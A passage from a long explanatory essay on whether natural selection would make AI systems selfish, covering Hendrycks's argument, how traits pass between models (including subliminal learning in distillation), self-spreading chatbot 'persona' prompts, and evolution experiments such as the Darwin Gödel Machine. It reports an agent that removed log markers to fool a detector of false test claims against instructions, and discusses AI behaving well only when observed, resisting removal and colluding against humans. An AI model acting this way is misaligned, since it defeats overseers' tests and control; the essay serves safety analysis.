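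The advantage of weaker side-constraints also depends on how often people discover offences. Suppose an agent willing to break the law would gain 2% more customers each month than a law-abiding one, but customers who discover an offence abandon the agent. It still gains about 1% a month if 1% of customers discover an offence, but loses about 1% if 3% do. Identical copies also share a reputation. If a thousand customers use the same model and each copy has a 0.1% monthly chance of exposure, there is a 63% chance that at least one is exposed within a month, and the developer might then withdraw them all. Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection by imagining agents that break the law only when the expected profit exceeds the fine.

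### Why he does not expect altruism towards humans

Natural selection has produced altruism as well as parasitism. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms usually used to explain altruism and argues that none would make AI systems kind to humans.

Reciprocity means helping others who will return the favour, or earning a reputation that brings help from third parties. He accepts that reciprocity could work while humans have something to offer. Once AI systems are far more capable, he expects them to cooperate with one another and to have about as much reason to cooperate with humans as humans have to cooperate with ravens.

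Kin selection favours help for relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, such help can spread if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. With a relatedness of one half, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because with relatedness near zero no realistic benefit would be large enough. But by the same rule, unrelated AI models would also have little reason to side with each other. Models from rival developers might not be close kin, though copies of one model would be.

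Group selection favours cooperative groups over groups whose members exploit each other. Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of humans and AI systems would lose to a group made up only of AI systems unless the humans contributed something. He also points out that cooperation within groups often goes with hostility between them, as among chimpanzees.

Hendrycks thinks that relying on AI systems to become more moral as they become more intelligent requires three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths would be good for humans if AI systems applied them, and that the systems would act on them. A powerful system that accepted utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, might decide to replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. Hendrycks does not claim that all three assumptions are false, but he thinks it would be reckless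 to stake humanity's future on them.

His argument about reciprocity is the most important of these for the near future, because people still control the computers. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will at first decide which AI systems receive computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow. While humans make that decision, helping them can be the best way for an AI system to spread.

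Selection favours an AI system for helping people only if they reward it more than other AI systems. If a system made people richer and they spent the money on all AI systems equally, it would gain no relative fitness, like the carrier of Yudkowsky's Frodo gene. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model where behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI system's immediate reproduction. In the model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour if the mixture grows faster in the long run. But if humans do not direct resources to helpful systems accurately enough, selection favours no helpful behaviour. Human control over resources therefore offers little protection if people cannot tell which systems are helping them.

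### Natural and artificial selection

Artificial selection is selection by people, such as dog breeders or AI developers. Developers can choose systems that serve them, but Hendrycks argues that competition constrains their choices. If a company picks the most profitable agent because its rivals will do the same, he sees little point in calling the choice artificial, since competition drives it. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

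Whether a customer or a predator causes a difference in fitness matters for predicting which traits will be fitter, even though Price's equation gives the same result in both cases. Hendrycks supports the link between selection and selfishness with lions, cuckoos and parasites, whose success did not depend on anyone's approval. If customer choice counts as natural selection, he must also count products that succeed by pleasing customers, and those are less consistently selfish. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this difference, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive.

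Hendrycks has a better argument about the limits of artificial selection. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people restrain themselves when they might be caught. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. If a selfish trait appears only when nobody is watching, systems with the trait pass tests as often as systems without it, so testing creates no covariance between the trait and fitness, however strict the standard is. A trait must be almost completely concealed to escape selection in this way. Hendrycks recommends inspecting models' internal workings because behavioural tests can miss concealed traits.

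### What counts as a generation

Hendrycks writes that "millions or billions of AI generations could pass" within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. Computers can copy files and edit code that quickly, but copying a model exactly, even a billion times, produces no new variation for selection to act on.

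Counting every adjustment to a model's weights would also be misleading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) compares gradient descent, the training procedure that makes these adjustments, to the development of a single organism. It compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. By this analogy, a training run with millions of adjustments corresponds to one organism's lifetime.

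Hendrycks also imagines systems that modify themselves thousands of times an hour. Such a system resembles Doolittle's potentially immortal entities, because each change stays in one system until someone or something copies it.

Yudkowsky counts generations by the share of the population that is new. His method can be extended to AI if one counts only versions that can differ from their predecessors and whose success affects which versions come next. If a company retrains its model twice a year and replaces every copy each time, 80 years contain 160 generations, however many copies it runs. A trait with a 50% advantage could spread from one system to 100,000 in that time, but a trait with a 3% advantage would need 768 generations.

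Other parts of an AI system can change faster. If a program revised the written instructions of a population of agents every night, keeping the most successful versions, 768 generations would take just over two years. But this works only if success shows quickly. In Hendrycks's story, a company trusts an advertising agent with vaguer goals after a successful year, so each generation of selection for that kind of trust would take about a year.

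Deliberate redesign may matter more than the number of generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models a population that adapts only as its better-adapted members spread, and finds that this can take arbitrarily long if those members are rare at first. In its models, when learning is effective enough, agents that search for their own improvements adapt fastest, followed by lineages that inherit what their ancestors learned. Rapid change in AI would then depend more on the aims of whoever does the redesigning than Hendrycks's comparison with biological generations suggests.

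### The argument against the seven conditions

Hendrycks does not address Yudkowsky's seven conditions for complex adaptations, and Yudkowsky did not apply them to AI. Comparing Hendrycks's argument with these conditions shows where the argument is incomplete.

| Condition | What Hendrycks offers | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | An argument that AI systems are easy to copy | Very little |
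| Substantial variation | An argument that many different systems will exist | How much they differ in selfish traits |
| Substantial differences in reproduction | An argument that people will adopt some systems more than others | The size of the differences |
| Lasting link between trait and reproduction | Stories about side-constraints, and the history of AI | Whether detection or regulation would reverse the link |
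| Faithful inheritance over many generations | An argument that each version resembles the last | Whether the resemblance lasts |
| Frequent births | An assertion that generations could be extremely short | What a generation is |
| Many repetitions | An assumption that competition will continue | Whether coordination will end it |

Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, the only remaining question is how intense the evolutionary pressure is. But this is the question Yudkowsky put to Metzger. Hendrycks expects the pressure to be intense if AI systems are numerous, varied and quick to adapt, and if competition is fierce. He gives reasons to think intense pressure is plausible but doesn't estimate how strong it would be.

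The gaps matter less for traits that do not need to evolve piece by piece. Removing a side-constraint is as easy as leaving out a nanomachine's shut-off circuit, and training might produce a capacity for deception without any competition between models. One-step selection could then spread these traits. But Hendrycks claims that AI systems "will likely evolve ways around our best efforts" at control, and selection could produce those ways only if improvements survived and accumulated over many rounds.

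### Competition among companies

Hendrycks often moves between competition among AI systems and competition among the companies that use them. He expects companies that resist handing decisions to AI to "simply be outcompeted". A trait can help an AI system in one kind of competition and harm it in the other. Suppose 99% of firms keep a hard-to-remove system each year, while 90% keep an ordinary one. The hard-to-remove system still gains on the ordinary one if it makes its firms 5% smaller than they would have been, because 0.99 × 0.95 is about 0.94, which is more than 0.90. It falls behind if it makes them 10% smaller, because 0.99 × 0.90 is about 0.89.

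Competition among companies can therefore weed out AI systems that exploit their owners, but it doesn't protect outsiders in the same way. An agent that breaks the law undetected can help both itself and the company that runs it while harming the public. Hendrycks makes a similar point about successful companies that pollute.

It is uncertain how strongly competition selects among companies. Dosi and colleagues found that manufacturers with a lasting productivity lead grew hardly any faster than their rivals, so firms that adopt AI slowly may survive longer than Hendrycks expects. Their managers could still copy the early adopters, which would spread the same AI systems even if no firm went bankrupt. Companies can also compete without selecting among AI systems. Hammond and colleagues note that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible. Two firms that use identical, unchangeable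 models would be an example.

### Later versions and proposed remedies

Later in 2023, Hendrycks restated the argument more cautiously with Mazeika and Woodside in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that natural selection "may lead to selfish traits" in the long run. They treat this as one part of a race in which companies and nations hand control to AI, and discuss rogue AI systems separately.

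Hammond and colleagues also make the prediction more conditional. They think competition could select for traits such as aggression and dishonesty if developers choose systems by their performance relative to rivals, or if the systems have opposed objectives. When only rank matters, a system can gain by harming a rival as well as by improving itself. They expect training that rewards cooperation to encourage cooperative traits, and they list as an open question whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance. This version is easier to test than the claim that natural selection favours selfishness in general, and researchers have begun to run experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which reports one such experiment, describes the earlier warnings as "largely made in the abstract".

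In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry restored the distinction that Hendrycks had set aside between breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They did not conclude that breeding is safe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite Hendrycks in arguing that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses. This is a serious problem for breeders, but it doesn't show that the systems that survive selection will be selfish.

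Hendrycks proposes several overlapping safeguards because he considers each one fallible. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral views, add an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and inspect models' internal workings. Cooperating AI systems could restrain any that seek too much power, although they might collude against humans. He also recommends aviation-style regulation, international cooperation to reduce competition, and withholding rights from AI systems for several decades so that people can still limit their spread. Müller and his co-authors focus on AI reproduction, and want centralised human control over it to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) reply that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment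 can evolve enough to warrant such controls.

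## What AI models inherit from one another

Hendrycks argues that each generation of AI systems resembles the one before. Corporations also resemble the ones they came from, but probably not closely enough for the effects of selection to accumulate. Yudkowsky did not apply his condition of faithful inheritance to AI. Doing so means asking how much of a trait survives each step from one system to the next.

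What an AI model inherits from other models depends on what people copy. Developers copy and fine-tune a model's weights, and they merge models by combining the weights of several into one. They also train models on another model's output, which is called distillation. They reuse the written instructions, stored memories and tools that a model works with, and they borrow training methods from other laboratories.

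| What people copy | How faithfully | Where variation enters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as a file | Exactly | Almost nowhere |
| Weights, followed by fine-tuning | Closely in most respects | New training data and the developer's choices |
| Weights of several models, merged | Partly from each parent | Choice of parents and of how to combine them |
| Another model's output | Loosely, and only through behaviour | Choice of questions, and the new model's own starting weights |
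| An agent's prompts, memories and tools | Text exactly, its effect less so | Edits by people or by the agent |
| Training methods | Loosely | Each laboratory's adaptations |

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Identical copies of a model behave differently when users ask them different things, but new copies of the file do not inherit those differences. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) concludes that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", because a single model cannot generate variants of itself. A file on a disk cannot do so, but people who download it frequently produce variants.

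*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing them. When developers upload a fine-tuned model, they can add a tag that names its parent. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantised copies, whose weights are rounded so that they need less memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

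Most lines of descent are short. The data contain about 191,000 links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child, but only about 41,000 chains of grandparent, parent and child, so roughly four in five fine-tunes descend directly from a model with no recorded parent. A few lines run to nearly 40 generations, still fewer than the 57 that a trait with a 50% advantage would need to spread from one member to 100,000.

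Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' descriptions on the site, which list details such as licence, languages and task. They scored two descriptions as similar if they shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and the resemblance decreased with the number of generations between them. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

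Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If every child changed a random tenth of its traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from a sibling in up to 19%, because both siblings would have changed. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same ways.

A model's licence, which states how others may use it, changed in 15% of about 320,000 inheritances, and its task changed in 23%. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the licences in which 84% of the changes ran in one direction, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For tasks the figure was 95%. Descendants also listed fewer languages than their ancestors, drifting strongly towards English only, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

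Laufer and colleagues think these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. They may be right, but a consistent difference between parent and child models belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation, not the selection term. Hendrycks calls this developmental bias. There would be natural selection if, for example, models with permissive licences tended to have more offspring than other models.

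The descriptions are also a poor guide to the traits that worry Hendrycks. An uploader can change a model's licence without changing its weights. Software writes some of the text, and about 30% of derived models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two siblings may therefore look alike only because their developers used the same program. The trees also omit some relatives, because models that a company releases in several sizes usually count as unrelated.

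Behaviour could be inherited better or worse than these labels. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Where that happens, a small change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour, unlike in the paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution that Godfrey-Smith describes.

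### Merging, and the trouble with averages

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in a base model, and two developers fine-tune copies in which it becomes 0.54 and 0.48. The average is 0.51, so the merged model gets half of each change. This usually works only if both parents descend from the same base model, because in models that started from different random weights, the weights at the same position in the file can play different roles.

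Averaging removes variation, which soon leaves selection little to act on. If every member of a population is the average of two random parents, the variance halves in each generation, and about a thousandth of it is left after ten generations. Biologists have known of this problem since the nineteenth century, when many of them believed that offspring blend their parents' characteristics. Genetic inheritance avoids it because parents pass on genes whole. Developers can avoid it by adding both changes in full, which gives 0.52 in the example, though two changes that worked separately may interfere with each other.

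So far, merging has had little effect on the family trees. Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than other ways of deriving a model and left it out when they measured how much models resemble one another. They expect that if merging becomes popular, the separate trees could join into one network, in which most models would have ancestors in several families.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

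Distillation needs no access to the teacher's weights. A developer can put questions to a rival's model, collect the answers and train a student on them. This is horizontal transmission between AI models, and one might expect the developer to control it by checking the answers first. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that checking may not be enough. Nief and colleagues describe the procedure:

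1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on a million such lists named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings.

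Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, which applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change δ to its weights. On any set of questions, its outputs differ from the base model's by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the first step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is δᵀJᵀJδ, which equals the squared length of Jδ and so cannot be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the questions are about. This does not guarantee that the student picks up a particular trait. If the student starts from different weights, δ no longer describes a meaningful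 change to it and the argument fails.

Perhaps only a small part of the data carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer. But finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, and a developer who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to do that.

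### How firm the shared-base condition is

Cloud and colleagues found that passing traits from a teacher model to a student through numbers largely required the two to share a base model. If so, a company's model could often pick up hidden traits when distilled from another in the same family, but would seldom do so when distilled from a rival's. Experiments in 2026 mostly support this requirement, with some exceptions.

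*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for any of three animals would pass between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction, and found no transfer. A Qwen student named tigers in 8.4% of answers before training on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher, and in 2.6% afterwards. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found a weak effect in a student built on Llama, another unrelated model, which never named cats in 1,000 answers before training and named them in a few percent afterwards. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture for transfer to occur. Its experiments used models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, which may explain part of the disagreement.

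Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between families through prose. Transfer through prose matters more in practice, since few developers train their models on lists of random numbers.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even between models with the same base. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million, and higher ranks have more. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The untrained model also mentioned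 them in 9%. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without it. Nief and colleagues' title therefore overstates their finding, although their results still show that a change in training settings can determine whether a trait passes on.

Skills can also pass between models in this way, though much of the accuracy is lost. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers, with the same base model as the teacher, improved on its original accuracy of 26.6% but stayed far below the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student that had learned from an ordinary teacher.

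All these experiments cover one step from teacher to student, as Phillips's study of law firms covered one step from parent to offspring, so they do not show how quickly a trait would fade over several steps. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than a policy of behaving well only when observed, which might have many parts that could be lost.

### Prompts, memories and tools

As well as weights, developers give an AI agent a prompt (a set of standing instructions) and often notes from earlier tasks and programs it can run. Rana and Singh count all of these as heritable. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run.

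A new agent that starts with those rewritten files inherits what the old one learned. Animals cannot pass on acquired traits genetically, so a blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls the agents' form of inheritance Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who believed that animals also pass on traits acquired in life. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this inheritance as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms, which have to wait for useful mutations.

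A computer copies a prompt perfectly, but the same prompt can have different effects on different models. One model can also behave differently under different prompts, as Nief and colleagues found with another of their student models that preferred wolves. They fine-tuned it with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 98% of answers, compared with 13% with no prompt and below 1% with the standard Qwen prompt. A descendant that inherits the weights but runs under another prompt could therefore lose the trait completely, or carry it unseen until someone restores the old prompt.

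Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They propose these records for regulation, but researchers could also use them to measure how well agents' traits survive from one version to the next, which is not possible with the labels on Hugging Face.

### Text that spreads through chatbots and their users

Some text may spread because of what it makes people and chatbots do. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found that some of their owners believed they had awakened a personality in ChatGPT. These "spiral personas" wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. With the personas' help, users posted "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", files that describe one persona in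 enough detail to revive it in a new conversation or a different model. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a sudden rise that April, and a decline in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of them.

If seeds work as described, they are replicators. A seed produces a persona, the persona encourages its user to post more seeds, and the new seeds resemble the old. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay responding to Lopez, argues that the text pattern is what replicates and that the persona is more like a symptom. In that case, a friendly persona would not be evidence that the pattern is harmless, because the pattern's spread depends on what users do with it.

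The evidence for this cycle is thin. Lopez collected the cases by hand from people who chose to post, so nobody knows how many users saw a seed and ignored it. Lopez tried only a few seeds, on a later version of ChatGPT, and judged that about half produced a persona with "the right sort of vibe", but did not compare them with prompts that merely asked for something mystical.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of personas went on to start a project of some kind. If all of those projects spread seeds, and half of all attempts to use a seed succeeded, each project would have to persuade about seven people to try a seed to keep the number of personas constant. Nobody has reported how many people each project persuaded. Personas that ChatGPT produced without any seed could also account for the growth.

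Lopez's own observations partly support this. The main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that strangers had the same supposedly private insights. Personas produced by the same model can resemble each other without having inherited anything from one another, like the factory-made replacements in Charlat and colleagues' simulation.

Where copying occurred, its fidelity is uncertain. Personas sometimes wrote in strings of symbols and emoji, apparently for other AI systems to read. Lopez gave one such message to several models and asked what it meant. Most of the translations shared some general ideas, such as freedom of thought and the need for community, but they differed widely in detail, and one model found no meaning in the message. Lopez judged the fidelity "rather poor". Spores in plain language are probably copied more faithfully,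 since users can paste them word for word.

A commenter objected that the essay left out why people copied the texts. The commenter argued that users who believe a chatbot is conscious and in distress have an ordinary motive to help it, and that calling them hosts of a parasite is like calling Christianity an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the texts would spread the same way whether or not their claims were true. Both commenters can be right, because a text counts as a replicator whatever people's reasons for copying it, but predicting which version will spread requires knowing those reasons.

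*Persona Parasitology* predicts that distinct strains should appear, each suited to its own way of spreading, which could help distinguish selection from mere repetition. Strains that depend on a long relationship with one user should become milder, because a user who breaks down stops spreading them, whereas those that only need someone to post text where future models will train on it can do more harm and still spread. According to the essay, if the personas still look uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, although there may have been too few generations for strains to diverge. At one generation a week, a version with a 50% advantage would need just over a year to spread from one user to 100,000.

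### Whether sharing weakens selection

AI laboratories constantly borrow methods, rather than weights, from one another through published papers, shared data and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory adapts these methods to its own systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that as innovations cross between lineages, natural selection "loses traction". A model may also take features from older models that are not its ancestors, which they call oblique transmission. They add that developers often replace a whole design instead of modifying it slightly, and that self-improving AI systems might do the same.

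Sharing methods weakens selection between laboratories' lineages. If one laboratory's models lead the average by 20 points on some measure, and rivals close half of the gap in each generation, the lead shrinks to 10 points and then to 5, and customers have less and less reason to prefer that lineage. But the gap closes because the better method spreads through the whole population, just as a successful business plan can spread without any firm producing a spin-off.

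Such exchanges can help organisms adapt. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking up genes that quite different lineages have already evolved. Sharing removes one of the delays in Yudkowsky's calculations, the wait for one change to become common before another can build on it, because a developer who reads about two changes can combine them in the next model. So although tangled lineages are a good reason to doubt that AI models evolve as animals do, they give little reason to expect slow change.

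Developers copy methods that produce visibly better models. They don't set out to copy a concealed tendency to deceive, but it could still spread along with something they copy for other reasons, as a harmful gene can become common because it sits next to a useful one. Fine-tuning a popular model would carry the tendency along in the weights, and distillation might pass it on through the data.

Training a new model from random starting weights completely blocks the first of these routes. It also weakens the second, because transfer through unrelated data is usually faint or absent when teacher and student have different base models. But a laboratory that fills the new training set with the old model's answers will still pass on the habits those answers display, including any that its reviewers failed to notice.

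## Experiments that put programs and AI agents under selection

To observe selection over many generations rather than a single step of distillation, researchers have to build a population and supply copying, variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction themselves. They began with short computer programs around 1990 and now use agents that run on large language models.

### Parasites in Tierra

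The biologist Thomas Ray described his system Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, and put it in a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. Whenever the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. It also flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3–8% of the original program's offspring contained a copying error. Ray set the programs no task, and their fitness was the number of copies they left.

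Programs soon evolved that were 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying. Ray called them parasites. They reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code, which Tierra's rules allowed. The parasites spread until hosts became scarce, then declined. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites", which took over the processor time of parasites that ran their code. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* also lists deception and evolutionary arms races among the results. Selection also made programs more efficient. One complete self-copier had only 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for Ray's original.

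Hyper-parasites had gained a new ability, whereas the first parasites had only lost a part, as a nanomachine might lose its shut-off circuit. Tierra is therefore good evidence that blind selection can produce exploitation nobody planned. This exploitation evolved in a world where no program could gain anything by being useful to a person.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a study at Harvard's Kempner Institute that replaced the programs with agents controlled by small neural networks. In one virtual world, 10,000 agents move around a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, gather food and water, and reproduce with random mutations, without a reward signal. Agents with better sensors reliably evolved to travel long distances between food and water. Sensors also affected whether agents evolved to fight, which can benefit them because the winner takes everything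 on a contested square. Useful behaviours appeared and disappeared by chance in small worlds but tended to last in large ones.

### A complex function in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used a similar system called Avida to study how selection produces complex features. Each population held 3,600 programs, all descended from a single program of 50 instructions. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing, and each copied program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. About a fifth of the first program's offspring therefore differed from it.

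Programs received extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed. The hardest, called "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. Performing it multiplied a program's speed by 32, and the shortest program the researchers could write to do so used 19 instructions.

Programs that performed "equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations within about 16,000 generations. The researchers then rewarded only "equals" in 50 more populations, and it evolved in none of them. The simpler operations rewarded in the first 50 had served as steps towards it, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of the eye.

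In one population, the researchers traced the 111 steps from the original program to the first that performed "equals". Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. One harmful mutation cut fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced "equals" and would not have done so without it.

Avida's large rewards helped traits spread quickly. A trait that doubles reproduction would spread from one program to 3,600 in about 24 generations if the programs mixed freely, while a trait with a 3% advantage would need about 550. Avida's programming language also tolerates random changes far better than most. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), small language models copy themselves with heritable variation, using code that a much larger model wrote. The simplest of them already copied itself too well for any improvement from selection to show, so the researchers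 deliberately built a poor copier. They also needed mutations that would change the copier slightly instead of breaking it, but ordinary Python code has few places where such mutations can occur.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Random mutation mostly breaks code, but a language model can propose sensible changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used such changes to improve a population of coding agents. Their system tests each change, whereas the hypothetical Gödel machine it is named after rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

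Each agent consists of Python code that gives a language model its tools and working methods. The model's weights never change. One cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
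3. The system tries the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it passes.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

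On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score had risen more, from 14% to 38%. The gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller. Some drop is expected after picking the best of many noisy scores, and a score on 50 tasks is noisy, with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Two comparison runs showed that self-modification and the archive both mattered. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, each new agent had to build on the latest one, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive avoided this by keeping weak agents available as parents. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored below their parents, and these drops resemble the harmful steps in Avida.

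The inherited features also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Tools and working methods may therefore carry over to a new model better than the preference for wolves, which depended on a particular prompt.

Selection was fairly weak because no agent in the archive ever died, successful parents became less likely to reproduce again, and there were only 80 births. Much of the progress must have come from the quality of the changes that the language model proposed, as it does from human designers in corporations. Later systems alter both how agents are selected and how they are changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and all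 its descendants). According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark omits safety, self-improvement could amplify bad traits over successive generations. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, reported a small example in 2025. Researchers had asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. The scoring program used markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. Any lineage that inherited the change would have kept the high score and been more likely to reproduce.

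### Selection among prompts in a simulated market

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents are told that the goal is to improve. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment in which they are not. Each population consists of 20 agents that run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their prompts. They receive an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. Agents that run out of money are removed, and the model creates their replacements by rewriting the prompts of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrites the prompts is told how the market pays.

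Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent breaks even if it gets 80% right. In the other, mistakes cost nothing but each output token costs one unit. The researchers also ran a neutral version without money, in which two random agents disappear each round and random survivors supply the new prompts. They ran each version ten times.

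| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The second market rewarded brevity and never rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

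The neutral version measures what Hendrycks calls developmental bias. Rewriting a prompt seems to make it more careful even without selection, although ten runs are too few to rule out chance. This bias could explain about half of the rise in accuracy under fines. Under the token charge, the bias would have worked against selection, but selection was stronger.

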